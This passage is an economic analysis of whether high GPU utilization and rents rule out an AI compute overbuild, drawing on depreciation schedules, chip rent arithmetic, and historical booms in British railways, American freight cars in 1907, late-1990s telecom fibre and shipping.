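If the $50,000 chip has no resale value, the yearly depreciation charge is $8,333 over six years and $16,667 over three. If the chip earns $20,000 a year after running costs, its owner reports a yearly profit of $11,667 with the longer life and $3,333 with the shorter one. The cash is the same in both cases, so the choice of schedule can't cause or prevent an overbuild, but it can hide one for a time. After three years, the chip is still on the books at $25,000 under the six-year schedule. If it can then earn only $10,000 more over its remaining life, the owner must record a $15,000 loss all at once.

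The main buyers used these lives for servers in their accounts for 2025.

| Company | Useful life | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 6 years | raised from 4 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | up to 6 years | raised from 4 in 2022 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some equipment, 6 for the rest | raised from 5 to 6 in 2024, partly reversed in 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | raised from 5 in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | raised from 5 in 2023 |
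| Nebius | 4 years | – |

Arpu reports that Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's finance chief, attributed the cut to the faster pace of AI development and expected it to reduce operating income by about $700 million in 2025. Google's change instead raised its expected 2023 earnings by about $3 billion.

The dates only partly support Feeley's observation that owners lengthened the accounting lives of their servers while H100 rents were falling, which sounds like an attempt to hide the decline. Only Amazon and Meta did so during the fall. Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave made their changes before it, when most of Google's and Microsoft's servers had no GPUs. But a life that suited web servers may be wrong for accelerators, and the amounts are now much larger. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue from a single quarter, $107.6 billion, becomes about $17.9 billion a year of depreciation for its customers if spread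 over six years, or $35.9 billion a year over three.

The chips in Amazon's warehouses will not reduce its reported profits until they enter service, when depreciation starts. Morgan Stanley forecast that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet could record more than $680 billion of depreciation over four years, assuming lives of up to six years for GPUs and 15 for buildings. *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026), a blog post on these forecasts, calls both assumptions generous, because a six-year-old GPU would have to earn enough to cover its power and space while competing with much newer ones. Oracle's yearly depreciation could rise from $4 billion in 2025 to $56 billion in 2029, or 28% of its expected revenue.

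### Burry against NVIDIA

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, believes that the hyperscalers use depreciation schedules that are too long, which overstate their profits. He also rejects the usual defence that older chips are still fully booked, saying it "confuses physical utilization with value creation". He compares these chips to the old planes that airlines keep for the Thanksgiving rush, which fly full on the busiest days but are worth very little.

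NVIDIA responds by citing the A100s that Kress described, which are six years old and fully utilized. It also argues, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, that older chips remain useful for lighter work such as inference. But in March 2025 Huang joked that once Blackwell shipped in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away".

Burry's logic is right, since the shutdown rule keeps a chip running even when it earns very little. But rents in 2026 are so far evidence against his claim that the schedules are too long. Tenants renewed H100s at their original price after two or three years. In October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour, more than twice a hyperscaler's full ownership cost, which SemiAnalysis estimates at $1.17. Huang's joke was also wrong, because Hopper rents rose even though Blackwell shipped in volume.

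Neither side has shown what happens when chips are plentiful. *Mind The GAAP Again* argues that old hardware earns money because customers can't get new hardware, and that its value will vanish once they can. This is the strongest reason to doubt the six-year schedules, and assessing it requires a closer look at what sets an old chip's rent.

### Old chips beside new ones

A customer who buys computing cares about the work done. If a new chip does three times as much work per hour as an old one and rents for $6, then three old chips are worth $6 together, and nobody with a choice will pay more than $2 for one. If the tenant pays for electricity and upkeep separately, the limit is

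$$p_{\text{old}} \le \frac{p_{\text{new}} + K_{\text{new}}}{k} - K_{\text{old}}$$

Here *p* is each chip's rent, *K* is its hourly running cost, and *k* is the number of old chips that match a new one. With *k* = 3 and running costs of $0.60 for the new chip and $0.40 for the old, the limit falls from $2 to $1.80. The 20-cent drop is the extra running cost, per old chip, of doing the same work on old hardware.

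The limit on an old chip's rent rises and falls with the new chip's rent. During a shortage, the new chip might rent for $9, which raises the limit for the old one from $2 to $3. The old chip can earn more than that if tenants can't find a new one at any price. The shortage that made Blackwell expensive in 2026 therefore also raised what Hopper chips such as the H100 could earn, which partly explains the H100's long life.

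Competition would reverse this. Suppose Blackwell's successor does three times as much work as a Blackwell GPU, and owners build enough of the new chips to push their rent down to $2.31 an hour, which SemiAnalysis gives as their full cost. A Blackwell GPU could then earn no more than $0.77 an hour, well below its own cost of $1.86, even if every chip of both generations were busy. To avoid a loss, its owner would need to have already recovered most of the purchase price. The factor of three is an assumption, and the actual speedup varies between tasks. Small models that fit easily on an old chip gain little from a new one, so running them would keep some old chips in use for longer.

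Second-hand prices look much worse than rents. By March 2026, used A100s had lost about 84% of their value, although A100 rents had just risen. Whether a chip's resale value was below its value in the owner's accounts depended on when the owner bought it. On a six-year depreciation schedule, a chip bought in 2020 had almost reached zero in the accounts, so its resale value was higher. One bought in March 2023 was still in the accounts at half its purchase price, but would resell for only about a sixth of that price.

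Rents and resale prices also measure different things, because a tenant pays for a chip that is installed, powered, networked and maintained, while a buyer of a used chip gets only the chip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an A100 rents for $1.20 an hour and that housing, connecting and maintaining it would cost a second-hand buyer $0.90. The buyer would earn $0.30 an hour, or about $2,600 a year, and would pay roughly $4,600 up front for two years of that income. If the buyer expects rents to fall below $0.90 after a year, the chip is worth only about $2,400. High rents and low resale prices can therefore coexist when powered space is scarce or when buyers doubt that the rents will last. In either case, lenders have reason to lend less against the chips.

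### How much more rents tell than utilization

Suppose someone again starts with a 30% chance of an overbuild, counting the chips on order as well as those installed. Rents several times above break-even would be likely without an overbuild, say 90%. They could also occur early in one, before the new chips arrive, say 40% of the time. Seeing such rents lowers the estimate to

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.40}{0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.70 \times 0.90} = 0.16$$

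A full fleet lowered it only from 30% to 27%. The 40% is a judgement, and it has to be fairly high because today's computing can command a strong price shortly before new supply arrives. In shipping, for example, record freight rates gave way to a bust.

Rents also depend on how much tenants can raise from investors, not only on what their customers pay. Parekh calculates that B200 rents rose 48% after late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A lab facing both changes would have to produce 2.9 times as many tokens per GPU-hour to keep rent at the same share of its revenue. Better software can help raise that output, and most labs pay contract rents, which have moved less. Still, Phillips (2026) sees the divergence as a sign that lasting profits are unlikely soon in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp,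 told Phillips that the companies using AI most are slowing their spending fastest. If that continues, investors will have to fund more of the rent.

Some tenants already rent more computing than they need. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, cites brokers who say start-ups are reselling computing that sits idle between training runs. One of these start-ups earns tens of millions of dollars a month, so not all the sellers are failing companies. Similar resales preceded the low H100 rents of 2024, but the brokers say the market is still small.

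The November fall in rents is weak evidence of an overbuild by itself, because rents so far above cost attract new chips and should come down even when the investment was sound. The level where they settle will be better evidence. If large Blackwell contracts settle near $3 an hour as 2027's chips arrive, a hyperscaler whose hourly cost matches SemiAnalysis' figure of $1.86 will do well. If they settle at $1.50, it will lose money on every new chip it rents out.

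## Did busy railways show that the railways were not overbuilt?

The AI boom has not ended, so nobody can yet check how well the GPU rents of 2026 predict its outcome. The outcomes of past railway booms are known. Railways had plenty of traffic in Britain in 1845 and in the United States in early 1907, but their owners were soon in trouble both times, for different reasons. Britain built far more railway than could pay for itself, while American railways mainly lost traffic for a couple of years.

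### Britain's Railway Mania

In 1845 Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway, which earned £6 million that year. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) describes the rush to build more, known as the Railway Mania. Investors had good reasons for confidence. The York and North Midland Railway paid a dividend of 10% for some years, and its £50 shares rose to £120. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) recounts that an earlier boom, in the 1830s, had seemed to collapse, but its lines succeeded and investors profited. These returns were stronger evidence than full GPU utilization, because companies normally pay dividends out of profit, while a busy GPU may be losing money.

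Companies needed Parliament's approval to force landowners to sell, so the number of miles Parliament authorised shows how fast the plans grew. Most of the spending came later, because a line took about a year to start and several more to finish.

| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8 million |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million |
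| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1 million |

Companies never built some of these lines, but the network still roughly tripled. Revenue reached £15 million in 1852, or about £2,100 a mile, only a sixth less than the £2,500 a mile of 1845.

The new lines earned little relative to what they cost. Railway investment from 1845 to 1851 came to about £168 million, and yearly revenue rose by £9 million, or 5.4% of that sum. If half of the extra revenue went on coal, crews and upkeep (an assumption), the return was 2.7% a year. That figure is slightly too high if traffic on the old lines would have grown anyway, but it may be too low because some lines had only just opened and had yet to build up their trade.

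Established companies had joined in the building, so the poor returns reduced their dividends too. Railway shares doubled between 1843 and 1845, according to *Railway Mania* (2011), a post on a financial history blog, and collapsed over the rest of the decade. By the end of 1849 Brontë's shares were down to £20, and she doubted they would pay any dividend that half-year. Hers were an extreme case, but Charles Darwin's main holding, in the London and North Western, had still lost about 55% from its peak.

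Railway companies kept building after their shareholders had lost confidence, because they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it for none. The shutdown rule that keeps an old GPU running also applies to half-built capacity, so a surplus can keep growing after everyone has recognised it.

### Could investors have known?

Odlyzko believes that investors in the Railway Mania could have seen that they were expecting too much. By his estimate, they were implicitly counting on railway revenue of about £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852, which was more than 10% of the whole economy and about as much as the country paid in taxes. He argues that an ordinary reader could have worked this out from the newspapers, but almost everyone was thinking about how to build the lines and very few asked how much traffic there would be. He therefore treats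 the episode as proof that markets can be badly wrong for years.

The economic historian Gareth Campbell (2012), in *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, found that share prices correctly reflected short-term changes in dividends, but that investors could not predict changes further ahead. On his account, investors behaved sensibly given what they expected. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, found little support for another explanation, that investors demanded higher returns as railways came to affect the whole economy and the risks of railway shares became harder to avoid.

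The two sides agree that current profits were a poor guide to later ones, but disagree about whether investors could have made better forecasts. Odlyzko's arithmetic is persuasive, but the £60 million is his reconstruction of what investors must have assumed. If Campbell is right that they looked only a short way ahead, many may never have had a figure for 1852 in mind, though Odlyzko would probably reply that they should have.

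Inexperience doesn't explain the losses either. Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined extensive investor records and found very few naive investors. Railway insiders invested substantial sums themselves and did no better than other experienced investors, even though they could see the traffic first hand. NVIDIA and the cloud companies may likewise be sincere about the demand they see and still be wrong about demand in 2030.

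### A full line and the line beside it

Suppose a railway from a port to a city can carry 1,000 tons a day and merchants want to send 1,200. A second company sees the waiting goods and builds a parallel line of the same size. If the two split the traffic evenly, each carries 600 tons and runs 60% full. The shortage was real, but at 200 tons a day it justified a line only a fifth as large. The second company takes most of its traffic from the first, so adding up the traffic each company expects overstates the total.

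A branch line brings goods to the main line and makes it more crowded. The branch's own income depends on the farms and mines along its route, and a queue at the port is not evidence about them. A full main line is therefore good evidence for adding track to that line, but much weaker evidence for building a second company's line beside it or a branch into empty country. A national figure for traffic per mile averages all three.

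GPUs are less tied to a place than railway track, because a data centre can answer requests from far away. A surplus in one region should therefore lower rents elsewhere too. Large clusters are an exception if Musk is right that their rents were still rising while rents for small ones fell.

### America runs out of freight cars

In January 1907 James J. Hill, who had built up the Great Northern Railway, warned in *The Transportation Problem of the United States*, a letter to the governor of Minnesota, that railroads everywhere were "taxed beyond their power". He wrote that freight traffic had grown 118% in ten years while the length of track had grown 21%, and that freight-car factories had orders for a year ahead. He wanted $1.1 billion of new investment a year for five years. Hill had an interest in persuading politicians to treat railways more kindly, but the congestion was real. That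 year North Dakota's legislature opened an investigation into how the state's regulators had handled the previous autumn's service failures, according to *Harvest of Death*, a state history article.

Much of the congestion was on the tracks and in the terminals. Hill calculated that the average freight car travelled only about 25 miles a day, which took two hours at normal speed. In GPU terms, almost every car was allocated, but the average duty cycle was about 8%. Hill thought there would be enough cars if the railroads could move them. He also pointed out that most new mileage was feeders and lines into new country, which brought more business to main lines that were already full. Part of the problem was organisational. According to the abstract of *Railroads and the Value of Property*, the car shortages had recurred since 1902, and railroads' insistence on ownership rights over their cars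 made it impossible to run the network smoothly.

Not all of the slow movement was waste, however. Slason Thompson (1910), in *The Railway Library, 1909*, explained that shippers had at least 48 hours to load a car and at least another 48 to unload it, so faster trains would have made little difference. Thompson ran a statistics bureau for the railways and thought their critics misused the mileage figure.

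He also published the American Railway Association's monthly counts of car shortages and idle cars. These counts appear below beside the number of new cars that railroads ordered, from *Orders for Freight Cars Placed by American Railroads for Domestic Use*, a historical series kept by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

| Quarter | Cars ordered | Cars short or idle |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 1907 | 52,780 | 150,000 short (February) |
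| April–June 1907 | 28,630 | 60,000 short (May) |
| July–September 1907 | 24,410 | 60,000 short (September) |
| October–December 1907 | 6,970 | 90,757 short (October), 209,310 idle (December) |
| January–March 1908 | 4,780 | 342,580 idle (January) |
| April–June 1908 | 4,380 | 413,605 idle (April) |
| October–December 1908 | 16,660 | 110,912 idle (October) |
| October–December 1909 | 63,880 | 35,977 idle (October) |

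In October 1907 depositors rushed to withdraw their money from New York's banks and trust companies, and credit became scarce across the country. That month an average of only about 4,100 freight cars stood idle, according to NBER's *Freight Car Surplus for United States*, in a fleet of about two million, so 99.8% of the fleet was in use. Six months later, nearly a fifth of the cars were idle.

The shortage counts were also inflated. According to the notes to NBER's *Freight Car Shortage for United States*, a shipper who needed 25 cars and asked four railroads for them was counted as short of 100. If every shipper had done that, February's reported shortage of 150,000 cars would have been a real shortage of 37,500. Nobody knows how many did. The same kind of double ordering may be inflating the forecasts of NVIDIA's customers.

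Falling orders gave an earlier warning than idle cars did. Between July and September 1907, railroads ordered 70% fewer cars than in the same months of 1906, although shippers were still short of cars that September. The railroads had already ordered about 584,000 cars in 1905 and 1906, and Hill wrote that raising money had not been so hard since 1893. A fall in orders, whether for railroad cars or GPUs, can therefore come from tight credit or a full order book as well as from weak demand.

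### Overbuilding or a fall in demand?

New cars did add to the surplus. Factories built 284,188 in 1907, the most in any year from 1880 to 1938, according to NBER's *Freight Cars Built, Total for United States*. Output was that high because cars ordered during the shortage took time to arrive. Thompson's figures show the fleet growing by about 5.5% in the year to June 1908.

The fall in traffic was larger. In NBER's *Railroad Revenue Freight Ton-Miles for United States*, freight traffic drops from 236.6 billion ton-miles in the year to June 1907 to 218.4 billion in the next, or 7.7%. But that second year began with about four good months. If traffic in those months matched the previous year's average, it ran nearly 12% below that average in the other eight. A 12% fall in traffic and a 5.5% larger fleet would leave about 16% of the cars idle, slightly less than the share the railroads counted.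 The lost traffic accounts for roughly 70% of those idle cars.

The railroads did not cut prices to fill their cars. Their revenue, including passenger fares, fell by 6.4%, about as much as traffic, so the price of moving a ton can't have changed much. This helps explain why so many cars went idle. Chips would also go idle at a cloud company that kept its list prices unchanged during a surplus.

The slump cut the railroads' revenue by $164 million and their net earnings by $111 million, according to *Railroad Business*, a newspaper summary of a federal regulator's annual report. Most of the lost revenue came out of earnings because most of a railroad's costs stay the same when it carries less, though a change in accounting rules makes the earnings figure less certain. The regulator blamed several bankruptcies wholly or partly on the loss of earnings. But it noted that the industry's net earnings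 were still higher than in 1905, and thought that the railroads as a whole had suffered less than people supposed.

In October 1909 fewer than 2% of cars were idle, and in the year to June 1910 freight traffic was 8% above its 1907 record. Most of the cars therefore arrived about two years too early, which doesn't look like an overbuild because a freight car can work for decades. The shortage of 1907 was a good sign of demand over the decade but a very poor guide to demand in spring 1908. Traffic didn't grow smoothly afterwards either. Railroads had 327,400 idle cars in March 1915 and only 19,000 in April 1917.

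### Useful railways that lost money

In the long run Britain's railway enthusiasts were right about demand too. They had imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and Britain's network reached 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. Revenue in 1905 was £109 million, far above the £60 million that Odlyzko thinks investors were counting on. In 1845 the writer William Aytoun mocked the Mania with a story about an absurd railway through the Highlands, but by 1894 the valley that readers connected with the story had two railways.

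Those results came too late for the original investors. For an investor who required a return of 5% a year, £1 earned in 1905 was worth only about £0.07 in 1850. In 1855 the *Economist* called the railways an honour to the age but, commercially, "great failures".

The lines were still useful. Before the railways, coal could double in price within a dozen miles of the mine, even where the roads were good. The railways cut that cost, and most of the gain went to the people who burned the coal or sold goods made with it. Almost all the lines stayed open, hardly any company went bankrupt, and Odlyzko thinks it quite likely that Britain as a whole gained more than the shareholders lost. An overbuild is a loss to owners, and it can happen even when the equipment is useful. The same could be true of GPUs. A researcher who rents one for $1 an hour benefits even if the owner needed $1.91.

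### How long a chip can wait

Chips have much less time than railways to recover from a bad start. Suppose that an asset earns only half its break-even income for its first *n* years and exactly break-even income for the rest of its life of *T* years. At a required return of 10%, the share of its cost that the owner recovers is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1-1.10^{-n}}{1-1.10^{-T}}$$

If the first two years are lean, the owner of a railway line with a 50-year life recovers 91% of its cost over that life, and the owner of a chip with a five-year life recovers 77%. America's surplus of railway cars lasted about two years. If the first five years are lean, the line recovers 81% and the chip 50%. British railway revenue took seven years to rise from £6 million to £15 million, longer than the six-year life that Google uses for servers in its accounts.

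Surplus chips eventually wear out, whereas surplus railway lines stay to compete for traffic, but very little of the world's AI computing capacity will retire soon because most of it is new. Capacity roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. The buildings and power connections last longer than the chips and are the closest equivalent to the railway lines. A company that went bankrupt in a chip surplus could leave its buyer a good site at a low price, just as the Mania left Britain a good network.

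## Was unused fibre the only warning in the telecom boom?

Baker bases his case for GPUs on a contrast with the telecom networks of the late 1990s, whose owners left most of their fibre-optic cable unused. He is right about that difference, but carriers had reasons to leave fibre idle that don't apply to chips, and idle fibre was only one of several signs of trouble.

### The boom and the bust

A fibre-optic cable contains strands of glass that carry data as light. A strand is "lit" once its owner has attached lasers, amplifiers and receivers to it, and "dark" until then. In 1996 Congress opened American telecom markets to competition. At the end of that year long-distance carriers owned about 2.9 million miles of strand along 107,000 miles of route, according to Kraushaar's *Fiber Deployment Update*, a survey for the Federal Communications Commission. More than a dozen companies then built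 new networks. Odlyzko, who had measured Internet traffic at AT&T's research laboratory, estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that long-distance strand mileage grew about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001.

Estimates of the spending vary with what they include. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*, from June 2001, gives $35 billion for 100 million miles of strand laid around the world in two years. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) gives more than $100 billion for the American networks and quotes a co-founder of Level 3, one of the new carriers, who recalled spending about $110 million a week. Alderson gives $2 trillion for 80–90 million miles. That can't be the cost of fibre alone, because it comes to about $23,500 per mile of strand, ten times what Kraushaar's figures imply ($65,000 per mile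 of route, shared among 28 strands on average).

Bandwidth prices collapsed as the networks opened. Dreazen (2002), in the *Wall Street Journal* story *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, reports that they fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, or 88% in all. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million by mid-2001. Most of the long-haul data carriers filed for bankruptcy, including Global Crossing and 360networks. Another 47 local carriers went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, according to Tunguz (2025) in *Circular Financing*.

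### Where the 97% comes from

Baker said that 97% of America's fibre was dark at the peak. Similar figures were already in print in 2001 and 2002, but they measure different things. The estimates below come from Dreazen, Hardy's *Is too much fiber not enough?* (2002) and Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (about 2003). TeleGeography is a telecom research firm.

| Estimate | Who made it | What it counts |
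|---|---|---|
| 3% in use | Merrill Lynch, March 2001 | average traffic as a share of capacity already lit |
| 35% lit | Merrill Lynch, March 2001 | strands with equipment attached |
| 2.7% in use | TeleGeography, 2002 | "installed fiber", in Dreazen's words |
| 10% of channels lit, on 10% of strands | TeleGeography, about 2003 | potential capacity, of which about 1% was lit |

The 3% resembles a GPU's duty cycle because it measures how heavily carriers used the lit strands. In the same study, 65% of strands were dark, not 97%. Merrill Lynch's analysts complained to the trade magazine Lightwave about the misreading. The magazine's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) adds that the 3% left out spare capacity held for breakdowns, about 40% of a typical network, and that data traffic might peak at 20 times its average.

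TeleGeography's 2.7% is harder to interpret. It looks more like a share of potential capacity than a share of strands, because TeleGeography later estimated that 10% of strands carried traffic. Potential capacity is what the cables could carry if their owners lit every channel on every strand. A channel is one colour of light, and a strand can carry many at once. TeleGeography's figures of that kind were 1.3% for the routes into Chicago and 1.8% for Europe.

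The related claim that 85% of the fibre was still unused in 2005 has no clear source. Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* (2006) reports that carriers were lighting more of the unused fibre and that the glut was shrinking, but it gives no percentage.

Some dark fibre was normal. Six long-distance carriers told Kraushaar how much of their fibre they had lit at the end of 1996. AT&T had lit 53%, Sprint 80%, and Qwest, which had just started building, 5.5%. Weighted by mileage, the six had lit about 59% before the boom had properly begun. OFS Fitel, a fibre manufacturer, put the historical range at 30–60% lit, so Merrill Lynch's count of 35% in 2001 was low but not extraordinary. The average use of lit capacity was much further from normal, at 3% compared with about 15% in the late 1980s.

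Baker's comparison uses two different measures. His number for fibre matches either the average use of lit capacity or the share of potential capacity, while "no dark GPUs" means roughly that someone has rented or is running every chip. Compute utilization of 20–29% in university clusters would also suggest a glut if readers mistook it for a measure of how many chips were idle.

### Why carriers left fibre dark

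Strands stayed dark because their owners still had most of the spending ahead of them. Otherwise, under the shutdown rule, prices should have fallen until customers filled every strand, since a dark strand costs almost nothing to keep. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Optical Fiber in Search of Users* reports Howard Janzen, who ran the carrier Williams Communications, as saying that it "takes a lot more money to light fiber than to lay it". Lighting a strand was therefore a new investment that had to pay for itself at the new, lower prices, and it made sense only after the first strand had filled up. The equipment for one strand typically had room for 8 to 40 channels, which the carrier added one at a time as traffic grew.

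Carriers had planned for some of the unused fibre. Most of the cost of laying a cable is the digging, so they put in many more strands than they needed, up to 432 in one cable, and left empty ducts beside them. If a trench costs $60,000 a mile and each pair of strands adds $100 (both numbers are invented), a cable with 12 pairs costs $61,200 a mile and one with 96 pairs costs $69,600. If the carrier buys the larger cable and lights 12 pairs, 87.5% of its fibre is dark, but the dark pairs account for only 12% of the cost. An unused GPU, by contrast, wastes nearly its whole purchase price.

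The equipment at each end also improved faster than anyone's traffic grew. The best systems put 4 to 8 channels on a strand in 1995 and 128 in 2000, by Alderson's account. Odlyzko estimates that the capacity of a strand rose about 100-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand rose only fourfold. If every strand had been full at the start, the share of potential capacity in use at the end would have been

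$$\frac{4}{5 \times 100} = 0.8\%$$

which is close to TeleGeography's 1%. Without the fivefold growth in mileage, it would have been 4 ÷ 100, or 4%. By this measure, 96% of America's fibre would have looked unused even if nobody had laid a mile of it after 1997. The famous percentage mostly reflects better lasers, and is a poor gauge of how much money carriers wasted on cable.

Odlyzko's impression is that much of the fibre from around 2000 was never lit, because better fibre came on the market. He adds that some carriers pulled the new fibre through ducts they had left empty. He gave this account in 2023 in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, on the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) mailing list for network engineers.

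Baker's argument still has some force. Carriers deliberately built far ahead of traffic so that a cable would last 10 or 15 years before they had to lay another. Nobody can sensibly buy GPUs that way, and the absence of large numbers of idle ones is evidence that companies aren't stockpiling for the 2030s. Amazon's racks in warehouses are waiting for power, which is a shorter delay. But a market can have far too many chips even if nobody planned to leave any idle. The closest thing in AI to dark fibre would be a finished, powered building that its owner has decided not to fill.

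### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

The carriers' plans made sense only if traffic was about to grow enormously, and many people believed it was. UUNet, the Internet subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days. A 1998 US Commerce Department report repeated the claim, with WorldCom as its only source. Traffic had grown roughly that fast in 1995 and 1996, by about 1,000% a year, when web browsers brought in the public. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed, from the traffic records he could find, that it only doubled each year from early 1997.

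Doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by 12.5 in a year. Odlyzko tested a similar claim, that traffic doubled every three months. American Internet backbones carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. After six years of such growth, traffic would have reached around 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users. Most users had modems that ran at 28,000 bits per second at most, and they were typically online for less than an hour a day.

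The Internet was also a small part of the whole. At the end of 1997 it took up 10% of the bandwidth of American long-distance networks and was growing 100% a year. Companies' private lines took 45% and grew 40% a year, and telephone calls took the other 45% and grew 10%. Four more years at those rates multiplies the total by

$$0.10 \times 2^4 + 0.45 \times 1.4^4 + 0.45 \times 1.1^4 \approx 4.0$$

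which is Odlyzko's fourfold growth in demand. If the Internet's share had doubled every 100 days instead, it alone would have reached about 2,500 times the 1997 total. A 500-fold increase in capacity would then have been much too small. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of Level 3, cited the rapid doubling to financial analysts as proof that American fibre could not meet demand over the next few years. Given the false premise, Crowe's conclusion was reasonable.

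People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that it routinely counted capacity as traffic. WorldCom later said that the number referred to the capacity of its own backbone, which it was expanding quickly to meet orders. Investors were therefore treating network construction as evidence of network use, and they could easily make the same mistake with GPU sales.

Many engineers knew that the claim was false. Odlyzko asked NANOG's members about it in 2010 and summarised the replies in NANOG's *off-topic*. By the late 1990s, veterans at large networks were sure that traffic was roughly doubling each year, but few said so publicly. Some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders, and others used the claim to argue for bigger budgets. At the end of 2000, managers at AT&T's own Internet service were still telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. AT&T's traffic was growing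 about fourfold a year, twice as fast as the market, but the tenfold figure had convinced its staff that they were losing ground. Usage data for AI are incomplete but better than the telecom data were, since the labs report revenue and outsiders can count tokens on some marketplaces.

### Sold out in the middle of a glut

Parts of the industry were short of capacity throughout the boom. The lit share of Sprint's fibre rose from 56% in 1994 to 80% in 1996. The engineers who replied to Odlyzko remembered a capacity crunch around 1997, because manufacturers didn't yet have routers and optical equipment fast enough for the traffic and local telephone companies were slow to supply lines. *Fiber Buildout Boom Continues*, a Channel Futures article from the build-out, quotes a remark that some carriers' networks were "running at frightening levels of capacity". Companies committed to new networks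 under those conditions, and the surplus appeared only after they had finished building. Idle capacity therefore gave much less cause for alarm in 1997 than in 2001.

Even a congested link was a poor guide to how much traffic a larger one would attract. SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, had an overloaded connection to the United States at the end of 1998. After it tripled the capacity, traffic grew faster for a short time, then returned to its usual growth rate. According to Odlyzko, traffic on that link grew 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001 while capacity grew 165% a year, or about 20-fold and 100-fold over the whole period. Users liked the emptier link because it was faster. An AI lab would probably use extra chips more readily than Swiss academics used extra bandwidth, but only as far as its research budget allowed.

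Customers could also lack bandwidth when there was unused fibre a few yards away. In Seattle an estimated 95% of the fibre was unused in January 2002, often close to the buildings it was meant to serve, because bankrupt or struggling carriers couldn't pay for the last connection. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) puts the cost of building those networks at $1 million a mile or more.

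In 2000, Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, and JDS Uniphase, which made lasers and other optical parts, struggled to keep up with orders. Corning's sales then fell from about $7.1 billion in 2000 to $3.2 billion in 2002. JDS Uniphase's fell from $3.2 billion in the year to June 2001 to $1.1 billion the following year. *Optical fiber market waits to rebound* (Graydon, 2003) reports that, according to Corning, the world market for fibre halved in 2002. The manufacturers' factories had been busy because carriers were laying cable, which the carriers paid for whether or not they ever used it.

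In 2000, Cisco's customers faced long waits for network equipment, and many double-ordered. Cisco stocked up on parts to match. Between the quarters ending in January and April 2001, its sales fell 30%, from $6.75 billion to $4.73 billion, and it wrote off about $2.25 billion of inventory. The recession and customer bankruptcies account for much of the drop, so we can't infer from the write-off how many orders were duplicates. The write-off still shows how quickly a supplier's commitments can turn into losses, which matters for NVIDIA now that it owes its own suppliers far more.

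Sellers went on predicting shortages after the crash. In 2002 OFS Fitel multiplied Merrill Lynch's new estimate of average use, 10.7%, by a peak ten times the average, and concluded that American networks would need 107% of their capacity that winter. Merrill Lynch thought peaks were only five or six times the same average, which put peak use at 54–64% of capacity, below the 70% at which planners usually add more. Carriers also had little money to expand, and Hardy notes that they were managing their spending to suit investors.

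### Lucent's loans

Some of the demand for equipment came from the manufacturers' own lending. Lucent, the largest maker of telecom equipment in North America, committed $8.1 billion to customers, equal to 24% of its yearly revenue. Nortel extended $3.1 billion and Cisco promised $2.4 billion. Lucent committed $2 billion to its best-known borrower, Winstar, a young carrier that sold broadband to businesses, then refused it a last $90 million. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001 and Lucent wrote off $700 million. Lucent's provisions for bad debts in 2001 and 2002 came to $3.5 billion, or 43% of its commitments to customers.

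Lucent's revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002, though part of that fall came from spinning off divisions. Some of the earlier sales were also false, including $452 million of equipment that Lucent had counted as sold while distributors still held it.

Tunguz thinks NVIDIA is in a much better position than Lucent was, and he is right about the supplier's own safety. Lucent's lending was about 50 times its operating cash flow for the year, whereas NVIDIA's guarantees come to less than two quarters of its profit. But a supplier that can afford its losses may still have sold more equipment than its customers could ever pay for. Lucent's smaller customers also needed outside funding, and it stopped suddenly. By Tunguz's account, local carriers could raise billions of dollars in January 2001 and nothing by April.

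## Why did fully employed fleets of ships turn into gluts?

Merchant ships resemble GPUs more closely than railways or fibre do. An owner can send a ship wherever cargo is waiting, so a surplus in one ocean soon lowers rates in the others. Owners rent ships out by the day, and brokers publish the going rates. Crew, upkeep and insurance cost little compared with the ship itself, so under the shutdown rule owners keep ships sailing even at very low rates. New capacity also arrives slowly, because a ship takes at least two years to build (Brancaccio, Kalouptsidi and Papageorgiou, *Rigidities in Transportation and Supply Chain Disruptions*, 2025). The main difference is that ships last for decades and improve slowly, so a new ship does not make an old one obsolete.

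Shipping also has a long public record of three figures that are hard to get for GPUs: the share of the fleet that is idle, the rate, and the order book. The order book is the capacity owners have ordered but not yet received, usually given as a percentage of the existing fleet.

### Feast and famine in the tanker trade

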